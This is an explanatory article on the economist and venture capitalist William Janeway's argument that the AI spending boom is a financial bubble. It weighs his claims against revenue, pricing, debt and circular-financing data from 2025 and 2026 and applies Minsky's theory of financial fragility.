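# William Janeway on the AI Investment Boom and the Risk of a Bust

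## Who is William Janeway, and how does he judge a bubble?

William H. Janeway is an American venture capitalist and economist. He is an affiliated professor at the University of Cambridge and writes for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers worldwide. Since 2025 he has argued that the boom in spending on artificial intelligence is a financial bubble, meaning that asset prices have risen beyond what any plausible estimate of the assets' future earnings could justify. He means this less harshly than most people would, because he thinks bubbles paid for much of the railway network, the electricity grid and the internet.

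In the AI boom, companies are paying for the data centres, chips and power supply needed for large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Much of this capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets) comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, an article from INET, a research institute that Janeway co-founded, cites a JPMorgan projection of the data-centre capacity that companies will build between 2026 and 2030, at an estimated cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

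### Career

Janeway studied at Princeton and then took a doctorate at Cambridge, where he wrote his thesis on the economic policy of the British Labour government of 1929–31. His supervisor was Richard Kahn, a former student of John Maynard Keynes. Unemployment rose from one million to two million in those years, and Keynes fought the Treasury over how to respond and lost. In *Keynes, Minsky, and Me* (2026), a paper based on a lecture, Janeway recalls that he could not bring himself to teach the economics then in fashion because it ignored how little anyone can know about the results of an investment. He left for what he calls a 35-year sabbatical in venture capital. He joined the private-equity firm Warburg Pincus in the late 1980s and backed the software makers BEA Systems and Veritas.

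In 1999, as the internet boom neared its peak, he sold his entire portfolio at a large profit. He credits the thesis, saying he had "seen this movie before". This is his own account, and one well-timed sale is weak evidence of a method, especially since he insists that nobody can know when a bubble will burst. He later returned to Cambridge and wrote *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, published in 2012 and revised in 2018.

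### Why he thinks innovation needs speculators and the state

Janeway starts from radical uncertainty, where nobody can put probabilities on outcomes. Keynes's 1937 examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. Investors who insist on a return they can calculate will therefore pass over the most novel projects. In a March 2023 interview with Project Syndicate, *William H. Janeway Says More…*, he said that a pure concern with efficiency directs money to the safest projects, whose results investors can confidently estimate in advance.

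In a 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York forum on ethics and international affairs, Janeway named two funders that do not need a near-term profit. One is a government with a mission, such as winning a war or conquering a disease. The Pentagon financed early research on semiconductors and computers and then bought the first products, so that suppliers learned to make them cheaply. Janeway said that 80 per cent of American venture capital since 1980 had gone into information technology and biomedicine, the two sectors in which the federal government had already spent heavily for decades.

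The other funder is the speculator. A company that builds a network needs several rounds of money before it earns anything, and the first investors will stay away unless they expect others to follow, as they do during a bubble. Janeway explained this to the journalist Jessica Lessin in a 2018 interview for The Information, *Bitcoins, Unicorns, and Why All Bubbles Aren't Created Equal*. Most of the ventures fail. Janeway accepts the waste as a necessary part of the experiment, and likes to say that it takes a hundred companies like Pets.com, a famous dot-com failure, to find one Amazon.

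This works better as an account of history than as a general rule. The introduction to *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* names the American interstate highways as a transformational network that the state planned, built and paid for, so a country can evidently get its infrastructure without a mania. Janeway's case has to be that speculators will sometimes fund infrastructure in a world where governments often won't build it.

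### Focus and locus

Janeway calls a bubble productive if it pays for technology or infrastructure that later raises productivity, even if its investors lose money. He has used versions of two tests to judge bubbles since at least 2013. In the March 2023 interview, he described them in terms of focus and locus. Focus is whether speculators are betting on assets that could increase productive capacity, as railways, electrification and computers did. Locus is whether the speculation is taking place in public markets, where shares dominate and leverage is limited.

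Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy assets. Janeway gave Lessin rough figures of at most one dollar of debt for each dollar of the investor's own money in the share and bond markets, against a reported thirty to one or more in the banking system of 2007. At one to one, the price of an asset can fall by half before the lender loses anything, whereas at thirty to one a fall of a little over 3 per cent wipes out the bank's own capital. The bank then stops lending, even to ordinary firms that had no part in the bubble. That is why Janeway said at the Carnegie Council that a bubble in shares should be left to run, but that there should be a crackdown once banks start lending customers the interest on their existing loans.

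The railways pass the first test easily. In *Productive Bubbles*, an essay for Noema Magazine, Janeway describes the British manias of the 1830s and 1840s. Parliament gave the new companies power to take land for their routes and limited shareholders' losses to what they had invested. Share prices doubled and money poured in. Prices then collapsed, but the track remained. The railways do less well on locus, at least in the United States. Promoters there built five trunk lines between New York and Chicago, enough, Janeway joked in 2013, to guarantee that none would ever make money. The financier J.P. Morgan then spent decades trying to stop the railway owners from undercutting one another, because the price wars hurt the bondholders to whom he had sold the railways' debt. So a bubble can leave something useful behind and still do much of its damage through credit.

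The internet boom of the late 1990s fits the scheme best. Speculators bought shares in companies that were laying fibre-optic cable or trying out the first online businesses, and some of the speculation spread to high-risk bonds. By Janeway's figure, the crash wiped out about $6 trillion of paper wealth, but the damage to the wider economy was modest and ordinary interest-rate policy could deal with it. The glut of cable made bandwidth cheap, and *Unicorns, Cheshire Cats and New Dilemmas of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2018) names YouTube and Facebook among the firms that later built on it.

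The housing boom of 2004–07 fails both tests. More houses do not make an economy more productive, and the money came through heavily indebted banks. When prices fell, the US Federal Reserve and other public bodies had to take on private losses on an unprecedented scale. Janeway told Project Syndicate that the boom left behind only abandoned and unfinished houses. That is too harsh, since people live in many of the houses built in those years, but those houses have not led to a new industry.

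Janeway relies on the economists Moritz Schularick and Alan M. Taylor for evidence that credit makes bubbles dangerous. In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (2025), the magazine version of his November 2025 column, he cites their finding that debt-fuelled bubbles have repeatedly set off financial crises over the past century and a half. Their 2012 paper, *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, used annual figures on bank lending in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, and found that the growth of lending over the previous five years helped to predict a banking crisis. *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), a follow-up with Òscar Jordà, is closer to Janeway's question. It compared housing and share bubbles across 17 countries over some 140 years. Bubbles that came with a credit boom led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries than those that did not, and housing bubbles built on credit were especially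 dangerous. These findings are good evidence for Janeway's test of locus but have no bearing on focus, for which he has a handful of historical cases and no comparable statistics.

### Did the builders go bust?

In the November 2025 column, Janeway also makes the much stronger historical claim that in each of the railway, electricity and internet booms, the companies that built the infrastructure "went bust" and largely new players profited from what they left. He was more careful in the Noema essay, where he wrote that many of the railway promoters went bankrupt, and in August 2025, when he referred to "serial bankruptcies".

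Some companies that built infrastructure in past investment booms went bankrupt, but others survived. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two big owners of long-distance fibre networks, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Level 3, which had built a similar network, never did and kept operating until a rival bought it in 2017. In electricity, Samuel Insull's holding company Middle West Utilities collapsed in 1932, but Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility at the centre of his business, survived and still supplies the city. The Union Pacific railway went bankrupt in the panic of 1893, while the Great Northern stayed solvent. Britain's Great Western Railway, which Parliament authorised in 1835, ran trains under its own name until it was nationalised in 1948.

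Investors in the failed companies lost their money, but many of the businesses carried on under new owners. The Union Pacific, for example, reorganised after bankruptcy and is one of the largest American railways today. The difference between investors losing money and a business closing matters for AI because, as Janeway notes, much of the investment so far has come from the cash of very large technology companies, which can write off a bad data centre and stay in business. Specialist builders that rely on borrowed money are more like the companies in Janeway's precedents.

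Janeway's point about delay is stronger, though his railway example overstates the wait. Construction of the first American railway began in 1828, and he dates the railways' "killer app", mail-order retail, to 1872. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in 1882, and Janeway places the resulting productivity revolution in manufacturing in the 1930s. But mail-order retail was only one especially striking use of the railways. They carried freight and passengers long before it, so investors did not have to wait 44 years for a railway's first revenue.

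### The start-up warning of 2018

Events have since tested one of Janeway's earlier forecasts about technology finance, which concerned "unicorns", private start-ups valued above $1 billion. He had already written about them in *Unicorns*, a 2015 essay for Forbes, where he pointed out that they did not fit his second test neatly. Big institutions were buying the shares privately, outside both the banks and the stock market. Relative to revenue, they were paying about twice the price of comparable public companies for shares they could not easily sell. He linked this demand to more than five years of real interest rates near zero.

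In the March 2023 interview, Janeway said he had correctly warned in 2018 that this bubble was "highly vulnerable" to a return to normal interest rates. His comments to Lessin in February 2018 were milder. He said the return of positive real yields was always likely to dampen speculation and seemed to be doing so already. He expected some unicorns to become profitable and saw no threat to the financial system.

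The mechanism he had in mind is discounting. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, a promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $90 today; at 5 per cent it is worth about $61. The same rise in rates takes only about $4 off the value of $100 promised next year. Start-ups whose profits lie far in the future therefore lose the most value when rates rise. Naked Capitalism's *Now It's Official* (2022) gave this explanation for that year's slump in venture capital.

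Speculation, however, did not fade after February 2018. American start-ups raised $330 billion in 2021, double the record set the year before, and the number of unicorns reached about 900, according to a New York Times report that Low (2022) reposted. The downturn came only when central banks raised interest rates in earnest. Berger-de León and Königsfeld report in *How start-ups can manage uncertain times* that the number of successful stock-market listings worldwide fell by about half in the first half of 2022. But Adebayo, writing for the entrepreneurs' network Endeavor, found that fundraising in 2022 was still high by historical standards.

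Janeway was right about what would hurt the unicorns, but anyone who had sold because of what he said in 2018 would have missed nearly four years of rising prices. Interest rates rose in 2022, but the pandemic's boost to technology companies was also fading. His warning in a January 2022 column, *Capital is not a strategy*, was better timed. He argued that cheap money had let founders and investors do without a business plan, and that this would work until the money suddenly ran out.

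### The columns from 2023 to 2026

Few of Janeway's columns from these years are about AI, and fewer still are about its finances. His Project Syndicate author page, *William H. Janeway*, lists a piece on radical uncertainty in July 2023 and, that August, a review of work by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on innovation and economic development. In 2024 he wrote about technological monopoly (April) and the neglected economics of the middle ground between firms and whole economies (May). In January 2025 he attacked economists' fixation with efficiency. The first column on the list with AI in its title, "In AI We Trust?" (21 February 2025), is about unpredictability.

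Janeway turned to AI finance on 29 August 2025, in a column on the AI and cryptocurrency bubbles and the Trump administration's cuts to science. It is less well known than the piece that followed. In the Arab News version, *What will remain after the AI and crypto bubbles?*, he wrote that crypto assets generate no cash, whereas AI companies will eventually have to earn enough to justify their valuations. He also wondered whether the AI bubble had already peaked with the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 that month, but by November he was reporting record valuations.

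Janeway's column of 7 November 2025 sets out his doubts about AI revenue at length. In a post that day, the economist Brad DeLong called it the best attempt at the question he had seen that autumn (DeLong 2025). *Keynes, Minsky, and the Economics of Uncertainty*, Janeway's June 2026 column, is mostly about the history of economic thought and discusses the debt behind the AI boom only in its closing paragraphs. Much of it comes from a lecture he gave on Keynes and Minsky in May, which does not mention AI.

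## Why does Janeway doubt that AI revenue will justify the spending?

In his November 2025 column, "In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals", Janeway asked who would pay for the AI build-out. OpenAI had announced plans to invest at least $1 trillion over five years. He expected spending on that scale to require heavy borrowing, which left "a narrow window" for LLMs to prove worthwhile.

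Janeway doubted that revenue from either businesses or consumers would justify the spending. Businesses would have to pay people to check the models' output for errors, and rival models might be too similar for their makers to charge much. Few consumers subscribe, so consumer revenue would have to come mainly from advertising. He also thought the profitable uses of a new technology tend to arrive decades after the infrastructure is built.

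### OpenAI's finances in 2025

OpenAI was his main example. Janeway reported that the company planned to raise $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank at a valuation of $500 billion. It had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and expected to burn through $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. The valuation was about 135 times 2024 revenue, but OpenAI was growing fast. A June 2025 news report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, put its annual recurring revenue at $10 billion. The valuation was still high relative to that figure, at about 50 times.

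Janeway's count of paying users was further off. He cited "various estimates" that about 11 million people, roughly 1.5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, paid for it. That is close to the 10 million in a New York Times report of September 2024, which Willison also quotes, so the estimates were probably a year old. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (2025) gives about 35 million paying users in July 2025, or 5 per cent of weekly users.

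That article came out after the column, but the lower number already looked too low given OpenAI's revenue. Eleven million people paying $20 a month would bring in $2.6 billion a year, barely a quarter of OpenAI's recurring revenue at the time, while 35 million would bring in $8.4 billion. The count has since passed 50 million, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Janeway's broader point still holds with the corrected number, since about 95 per cent of users still pay nothing.

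### Errors and the cost of checking them

Janeway set out his doubts about reliability in February 2025 in "In AI We Trust?", a Project Syndicate review of books by the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Janeway argued that because an LLM has no awareness of its own deficiencies, it makes errors it "cannot detect or correct".

In the November column, Janeway argued that finding an AI tool's mistakes can cost more than the tool saves. Suppose the tool saves a junior programmer six hours at $50 an hour, but a senior engineer then spends four extra hours, at $100 an hour, finding the mistakes. The firm has spent $400 to save $300. Janeway thought this could happen wherever mistakes are expensive, as in financial software.

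Janeway cited two studies of whether businesses gain from AI. The better one is by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats, which agents could ignore. This let the economists compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved by more than 30 per cent. Janeway added that their skills lasted and that customers asked for a supervisor less often.

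This is strong evidence about one job at one firm, where a person read every suggestion before a customer saw it. It does not settle whether AI revenue will justify the spending, because the gain goes first to the employer. If an agent costs $40,000 a year, 15 per cent more output is worth about $6,000, which is the most a seller of AI could charge. How much of that sellers get depends on competition among them.

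The other study, from MIT's Project NANDA, is the source of the well-known claim that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots fail. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They blamed the failures on a "learning gap" between the few firms that got expert help fitting AI to back-office work and those that built their own tools for sales and marketing.

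Janeway conceded that the survey was less rigorous than the customer-service study, but he repeated the survey's misleading headline figure of 95 per cent. That figure concerns tools built for a specific task. About 60 per cent of the organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. So about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95 per cent never ran one. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40 per cent of organisations deploying them. NANDA's report recommended AI agents as the remedy, and NANDA develops technology for them.

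Janeway relied on anecdotes about programming, though better evidence was available. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had sped them up.

The tools have changed a great deal since then. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) dates the explosive growth of coding agents to November 2025, the month of Janeway's column. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. It is no longer fair to say that the tools "cannot detect or correct" mistakes, because agents catch many that would once have reached the reviewer.

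Businesses have responded by buying coding tools, which Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, credits with winning the corporate market for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Code review has become the least convincing of the column's examples, though someone still has to decide whether a program that passes its tests does what a bank needs.

### The pricing problem

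Janeway's argument about prices is based on the gap between average cost and marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit once the plant has been built. The argument would hold even if the models were reliable.

AI companies charge business users by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose a hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years and can sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year. It can sell 5,000 trillion tokens over its life, so the owner must earn $2 per million to recover the $10 billion. Electricity and other running costs add $0.50 per million, which is the marginal cost. Ignoring interest, the owner breaks even at $2.50 per million tokens.

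Now suppose that two companies own identical centres and sell equally good tokens, but customers want only 1,000 trillion tokens a year between them. If both charge $2.50 per million tokens, each sells half its capacity and earns $1 billion a year after running costs, half of what it needs. If one cuts its price to $2.40, it takes every customer and earns $1.9 billion, while the other earns nothing. The other company's best reply is to charge $2.30, and the cuts continue. Each cut makes sense as long as the price stays above the running cost of $0.50, because the companies have already spent the $10 billion and can't get it back by switching off the machines. At $0.60, a company with the whole market would earn only $100 million a year. At $0.50, sales only cover running costs, so both companies lose their entire investment.

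Bankruptcy may not end the price war, because someone who buys a failed centre for $1 billion can break even at a price of $0.70. Janeway notes that earlier industries with this problem ended up as regulated monopolies or cartels, so the losses may not be permanent, but the original investors may have lost their money before the industry recovers.

The example assumes that the centres have spare capacity. If customers wanted every token both centres could produce, neither owner would gain by cutting prices. Better software could also lower prices without causing losses. If it let the same centre produce four times as many tokens for the same running costs, the break-even price would fall to about $0.63.

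Prices fell for both reasons in 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80 per cent in July, and on 22 September it and Anthropic both released cheaper models. Anthropic said its new model needed less computing power to run. But Woolf also points out that without the cut, OpenAI's small model would have been worse value than a rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that programmers can switch models by changing a setting. This kind of competition is close to what Janeway meant by commodification.

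Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that two indexes of token prices had fallen by about half from their peaks earlier in the year. Part of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models and from long agent sessions, which reuse stored text at a discount, so like-for-like prices fell less. More worryingly, businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September even though they used more of them, according to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Woolf cites data from another firm, Vercel, showing that total spending kept rising as prices fell. Each firm's data covers only its own customers, so it is hard to know which is typical.

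Prices at the leading companies are still well above marginal cost. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, against total third-quarter revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). DeepSeek's prices may be closer to marginal cost. An unnamed industry insider told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that they were approaching the cost of the electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026), though one anonymous remark is weak evidence.

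Spare capacity, the other ingredient, began to appear in November. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's best chips falling by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. It attributes the falls to new American export controls, which left extra chips in the domestic market, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX cut its rental prices for small clusters, said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers also described start-ups quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented. A few weeks of falling prices could reflect a temporary glut, but a lasting one would bring the market much closer to the invented example.

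### Consumers and advertising

Janeway argued that if most consumers won't pay, AI companies will have to compete with Google and the social networks for advertising in a mature market. OpenAI turned to advertising in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called it a "last resort". Landymore reports that by August the business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is less than 3 per cent of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026.

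The location of ChatGPT's users limits how much it can earn from advertising. Almost 90 per cent of its weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, and advertisers pay far less to reach most of them. Pinterest, for instance, makes $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere.

Janeway was right that advertising would be a hard way to pay for data centres. He was too pessimistic about selling to businesses, because OpenAI said in November 2026 that they now accounted for most of its sales.

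### How long do profitable uses take?

Janeway used the delays in past booms to warn investors in LLMs not to expect quick returns. As with the railways, the wait in each of his other cases depends heavily on which use he picks, because people were using or paying for the technology much earlier:

| Technology | Janeway's starting point | Janeway's profitable use | Wait | An earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
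| Railways | First US construction, 1828 | Mail-order retail, 1872 | 44 years | Passengers and freight, from 1830 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street station, 1882 | Factory productivity, 1930s | About 50 years | Electric light, from 1882 |
| Petrol engine | Otto's engine, 1876 | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 32 years | Engines for workshops, from the 1870s |
| Microchip | Kilby's circuit, 1958 | IBM PC, 1981 | 23 years | Missiles and spacecraft, from the early 1960s |
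| Internet | First demonstration, 1972 | Amazon, 1994 | 22 years | Paid dial-up access, from 1989 |

The starting points are just as flexible. Amazon opened before the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, so there was no wait at all if we count from when speculators began investing heavily. For AI, Janeway counts roughly from ChatGPT's release. But in his February 2025 review, he traced today's LLMs back to the perceptron, a simple image-recognition system of the late 1950s. If we count from then, the two-generation wait is already over, and coding agents arrived when expected.

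The dates do support a narrower claim, that the largest gains come late, after firms have reorganised around the technology. The builders can survive that wait if the early uses pay well enough. Railway track could last the decades it took for mail order to develop, but AI companies have less time because their equipment wears out sooner. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a statement from Google's results that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years.

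### Revenue and spending in late 2026

Both leading AI companies have grown much faster than Janeway's column would have led a reader to expect, but their finances now look very different:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, including stock-based pay | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Recent valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.4 trillion (market) |

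OpenAI's position is close to what Janeway feared. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The total for those two years is about three quarters of the $115 billion that Janeway quoted for the whole period to 2029. OpenAI also forecast that revenue would triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. Revenue would have to grow much faster to meet that forecast. Annualised revenue, the latest sales rate projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

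Anthropic is a better counterexample to Janeway's view than any available in 2025. It disclosed its accounts in a share prospectus, which it amended on 2 November to add the third quarter. Its quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan reports that the operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its operating margin was 15 per cent excluding the charitable charges and stock-based pay. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so that margin overstates the company's profitability, but a company this close to breaking even plainly has customers who value its product.

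Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, some 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing. It will have to keep growing quickly for years to afford that.

The hyperscalers are spending even more. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 per cent in a year, and that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent to $62 billion over the year to September. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. But some of that demand comes from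 OpenAI and Anthropic, so cloud revenue is partly the AI companies' own spending counted again.

If all four companies divide their spending as Google does, about $475 billion of the 2026 total will go on equipment with a six-year life. To replace it, they must recover nearly $80 billion a year, on top of what they pay for buildings, electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion. The hyperscalers also earn money from many other customers and use some of the equipment themselves, so this comparison doesn't show that they can't recover the spending. But the $80 billion covers only the equipment bought in 2026. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which would add roughly another $110 billion a year.

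## How does Minsky's theory of financial fragility apply to the AI boom?

If AI revenue arrives late or falls short, the harm will depend heavily on how much the builders have borrowed. In June 2026 Janeway discussed this borrowing using the ideas of Hyman Minsky (1919–96), an American economist who argued that long periods of prosperity make a financial system fragile. Janeway knew Minsky personally through a cousin, who sat with Minsky on the board of a St. Louis bank and introduced them over dinner in the mid-1980s.

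### How stability breeds risk

Minsky pictured every firm as a small bank, with assets that bring cash in and debts that take cash out. A firm borrows less if it fears that its project won't earn enough, or if its lender fears that it won't repay. Janeway stresses Minsky's point that both fears are "subjective valuations", because nobody knows the true odds.

These fears fade in good years. Suppose a bank will lend only half the price of a building. After five years without a default, its managers have evidence that they were too cautious, so they lend 70 per cent, and later 85. This can happen without anyone being greedy or stupid. But the building's price can now fall by only 15 per cent before the bank loses anything, instead of by half. This is what Janeway means when he writes that stability is itself destabilising. The studies of credit booms that he relies on found that lending grew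 quickly before many banking crises. This fits the theory, but it does not show that growing confidence caused the lending.

### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. A hypothetical firm that owes $10 billion at 8 per cent interest and must repay $1 billion of principal each year needs $1.8 billion in the first year, including $0.8 billion for interest.

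| Cash flow in the year | Kind of finance | How the firm meets its debts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion or more | Hedge | Pays interest and principal from income |
| $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion | Speculative | Pays the interest, but borrows again to repay some of the principal |
| Below $0.8 billion | Ponzi | Borrows even to pay the interest |

A firm can move down the table without borrowing any more. A firm with $0.9 billion of cash flow becomes a Ponzi borrower if its interest rate rises to 10 per cent, because it then owes $1 billion of interest. Falling prices have the same effect. If the firm sells $2.4 billion of computing a year and spends $0.6 billion on running costs, it has the $1.8 billion it needs. If the price then halves and it sells the same amount of computing, its cash flow drops to $0.6 billion, but its debt stays the same because the loan contract fixes it in dollars.

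Ponzi finance is not necessarily fraud. A company building a power station often borrows to pay interest during construction, which is sensible if the station later earns enough. But the debt grows in the meantime. If the hypothetical firm's cash flow stayed at $0.5 billion, it would owe nearly $11.8 billion after five years, and the added debt would have bought no new assets.

A firm fails when it reaches what Minsky called the "survival constraint", the point at which it can raise no more cash from operations, issuing securities or selling assets. A Ponzi borrower with patient lenders can avoid that point for years, while a speculative borrower with a decent business can reach it in weeks if the credit market shuts just as a loan falls due. Janeway says that start-ups always face this threat and that bubbles relieve it for a while.

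Janeway's example of a system near the end of the process dates from 2006, two years before Lehman Brothers failed. Banks were financing corporate buyouts with "PIK-toggle" (payment-in-kind) loans, which let the borrower pay interest either in cash or by issuing more debt. He thinks this was the clearest possible evidence of a Ponzi phase. He adds that investors could insure against a fall in American shares over three years for only 2 per cent a year.

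These loans were good evidence that lenders had stopped worrying, but weaker evidence of Ponzi finance, because a borrower with the right to skip cash interest may never use that right. The crisis also started in mortgages, not in corporate buyouts. And Janeway was describing the sign twenty years later, when the outcome was known.

### What Janeway wrote about AI and debt

Janeway's November 2025 column does not mention Minsky. In it, he saw an early sign of leverage in a debt package of about $38 billion for Oracle, a database company that was late to start renting out computing for AI. He expected much more borrowing because of OpenAI's $1 trillion plan.

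In the June 2026 column, Janeway writes that the technology giants' cash flow "has been giving way to" a rapidly growing volume of debt. He asks whether AI applications will bring in enough cash soon enough, both for the industry as a whole and for particular companies. He says the boom "cries out for analysis" along Minsky's lines, but he does not attempt that analysis or call any AI company a hedge, speculative or Ponzi borrower.

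He was right about the direction. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. But cash flow still pays for most of the building. Even if the hyperscalers spent all their bond money on data centres, it would cover less than half of what the four largest alone plan to spend this year.

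The shift to debt also fits Minsky's theory imperfectly. He describes borrowers and lenders gradually becoming less cautious, but the hyperscalers turned to the bond market within a couple of years, largely because their spending plans had outgrown even their enormous profits. The result may be just as fragile, but their lenders have not had a long run of good AI loans to make them complacent.

### Circular financing

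In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. In the November column, Janeway compared the loop linking chipmakers, cloud providers and OpenAI to the exotic derivatives that fuelled the 2008 crisis. The best-known deal was Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the plan had added to investors' fears of a bubble. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes more links in the loop. OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also sells chips to CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company of which it owns about 5 per cent. CoreWeave's biggest customer is Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

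In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting a data centre. The data centre's owner then spends $7 billion of the rent on chips. The owner reports $10 billion of revenue and the chipmaker $7 billion, although nobody outside these three companies has bought anything. The sales are real, but they will continue only if the developer finds new investors or paying customers. The owner may look like a hedge borrower because the rent covers its debt payments, but its tenant is paying that rent out of new investment.

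*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Nvidia's deals with those of Lucent, a telephone-equipment maker that lent customers money to buy its products in the 1990s. When many of those customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales.

Some of today's deals look safer. Global Finance's *The Circle Game* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia together invested about $15 billion in Anthropic, which was to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. That was a very large commitment for a company of Anthropic's size in 2025, but its revenue has since grown so fast that most of the money for such a contract can now come from customers rather than from Microsoft and Nvidia.

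The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Part of the problem is the special purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows to build a data centre. A hyperscaler promises to lease the building or guarantees the debt, but the loan may not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure measures exposure and does not forecast losses. It includes leases and purchase commitments, and covers Oracle and SpaceX as well as the four largest companies.

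### Four kinds of AI borrower

The labels that follow apply Minsky's categories to today's companies, but they are not Janeway's verdict. Many of these companies borrow to expand rather than to pay old debts, so it helps to ask what would happen to each one if it stopped building tomorrow.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are in hedge finance. They had $62 billion left over in the year to September after paying for their capital spending. At an assumed 5 per cent, the interest on $305 billion of new bonds would be about $15 billion a year. If they stopped building, they would have far more cash than they needed to pay their creditors. But their free cash flow has been shrinking fast as spending rises.

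Oracle is closer to speculative finance. Its operations brought in $32 billion after interest in the year to May 2026, but it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, puts its borrowings at about $125 billion, against $36 billion of cash. In October Oracle promised to raise at most another $10 billion of debt and $10 billion of equity through fiscal 2030. The limit excludes refinancing, so Oracle still expects to replace old loans with new ones. It could probably repay its loans from income if it stopped building, but it has signed contracts to deliver the capacity.

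In September Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of operating cash flow on quarterly revenue of only $19.3 billion. A company can hardly collect more than its revenue, after expenses, unless customers are paying in advance. Oracle said in June that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware. These arrangements protect Oracle from some of the cost of obsolete chips, but it can't collect the prepaid cash again later.

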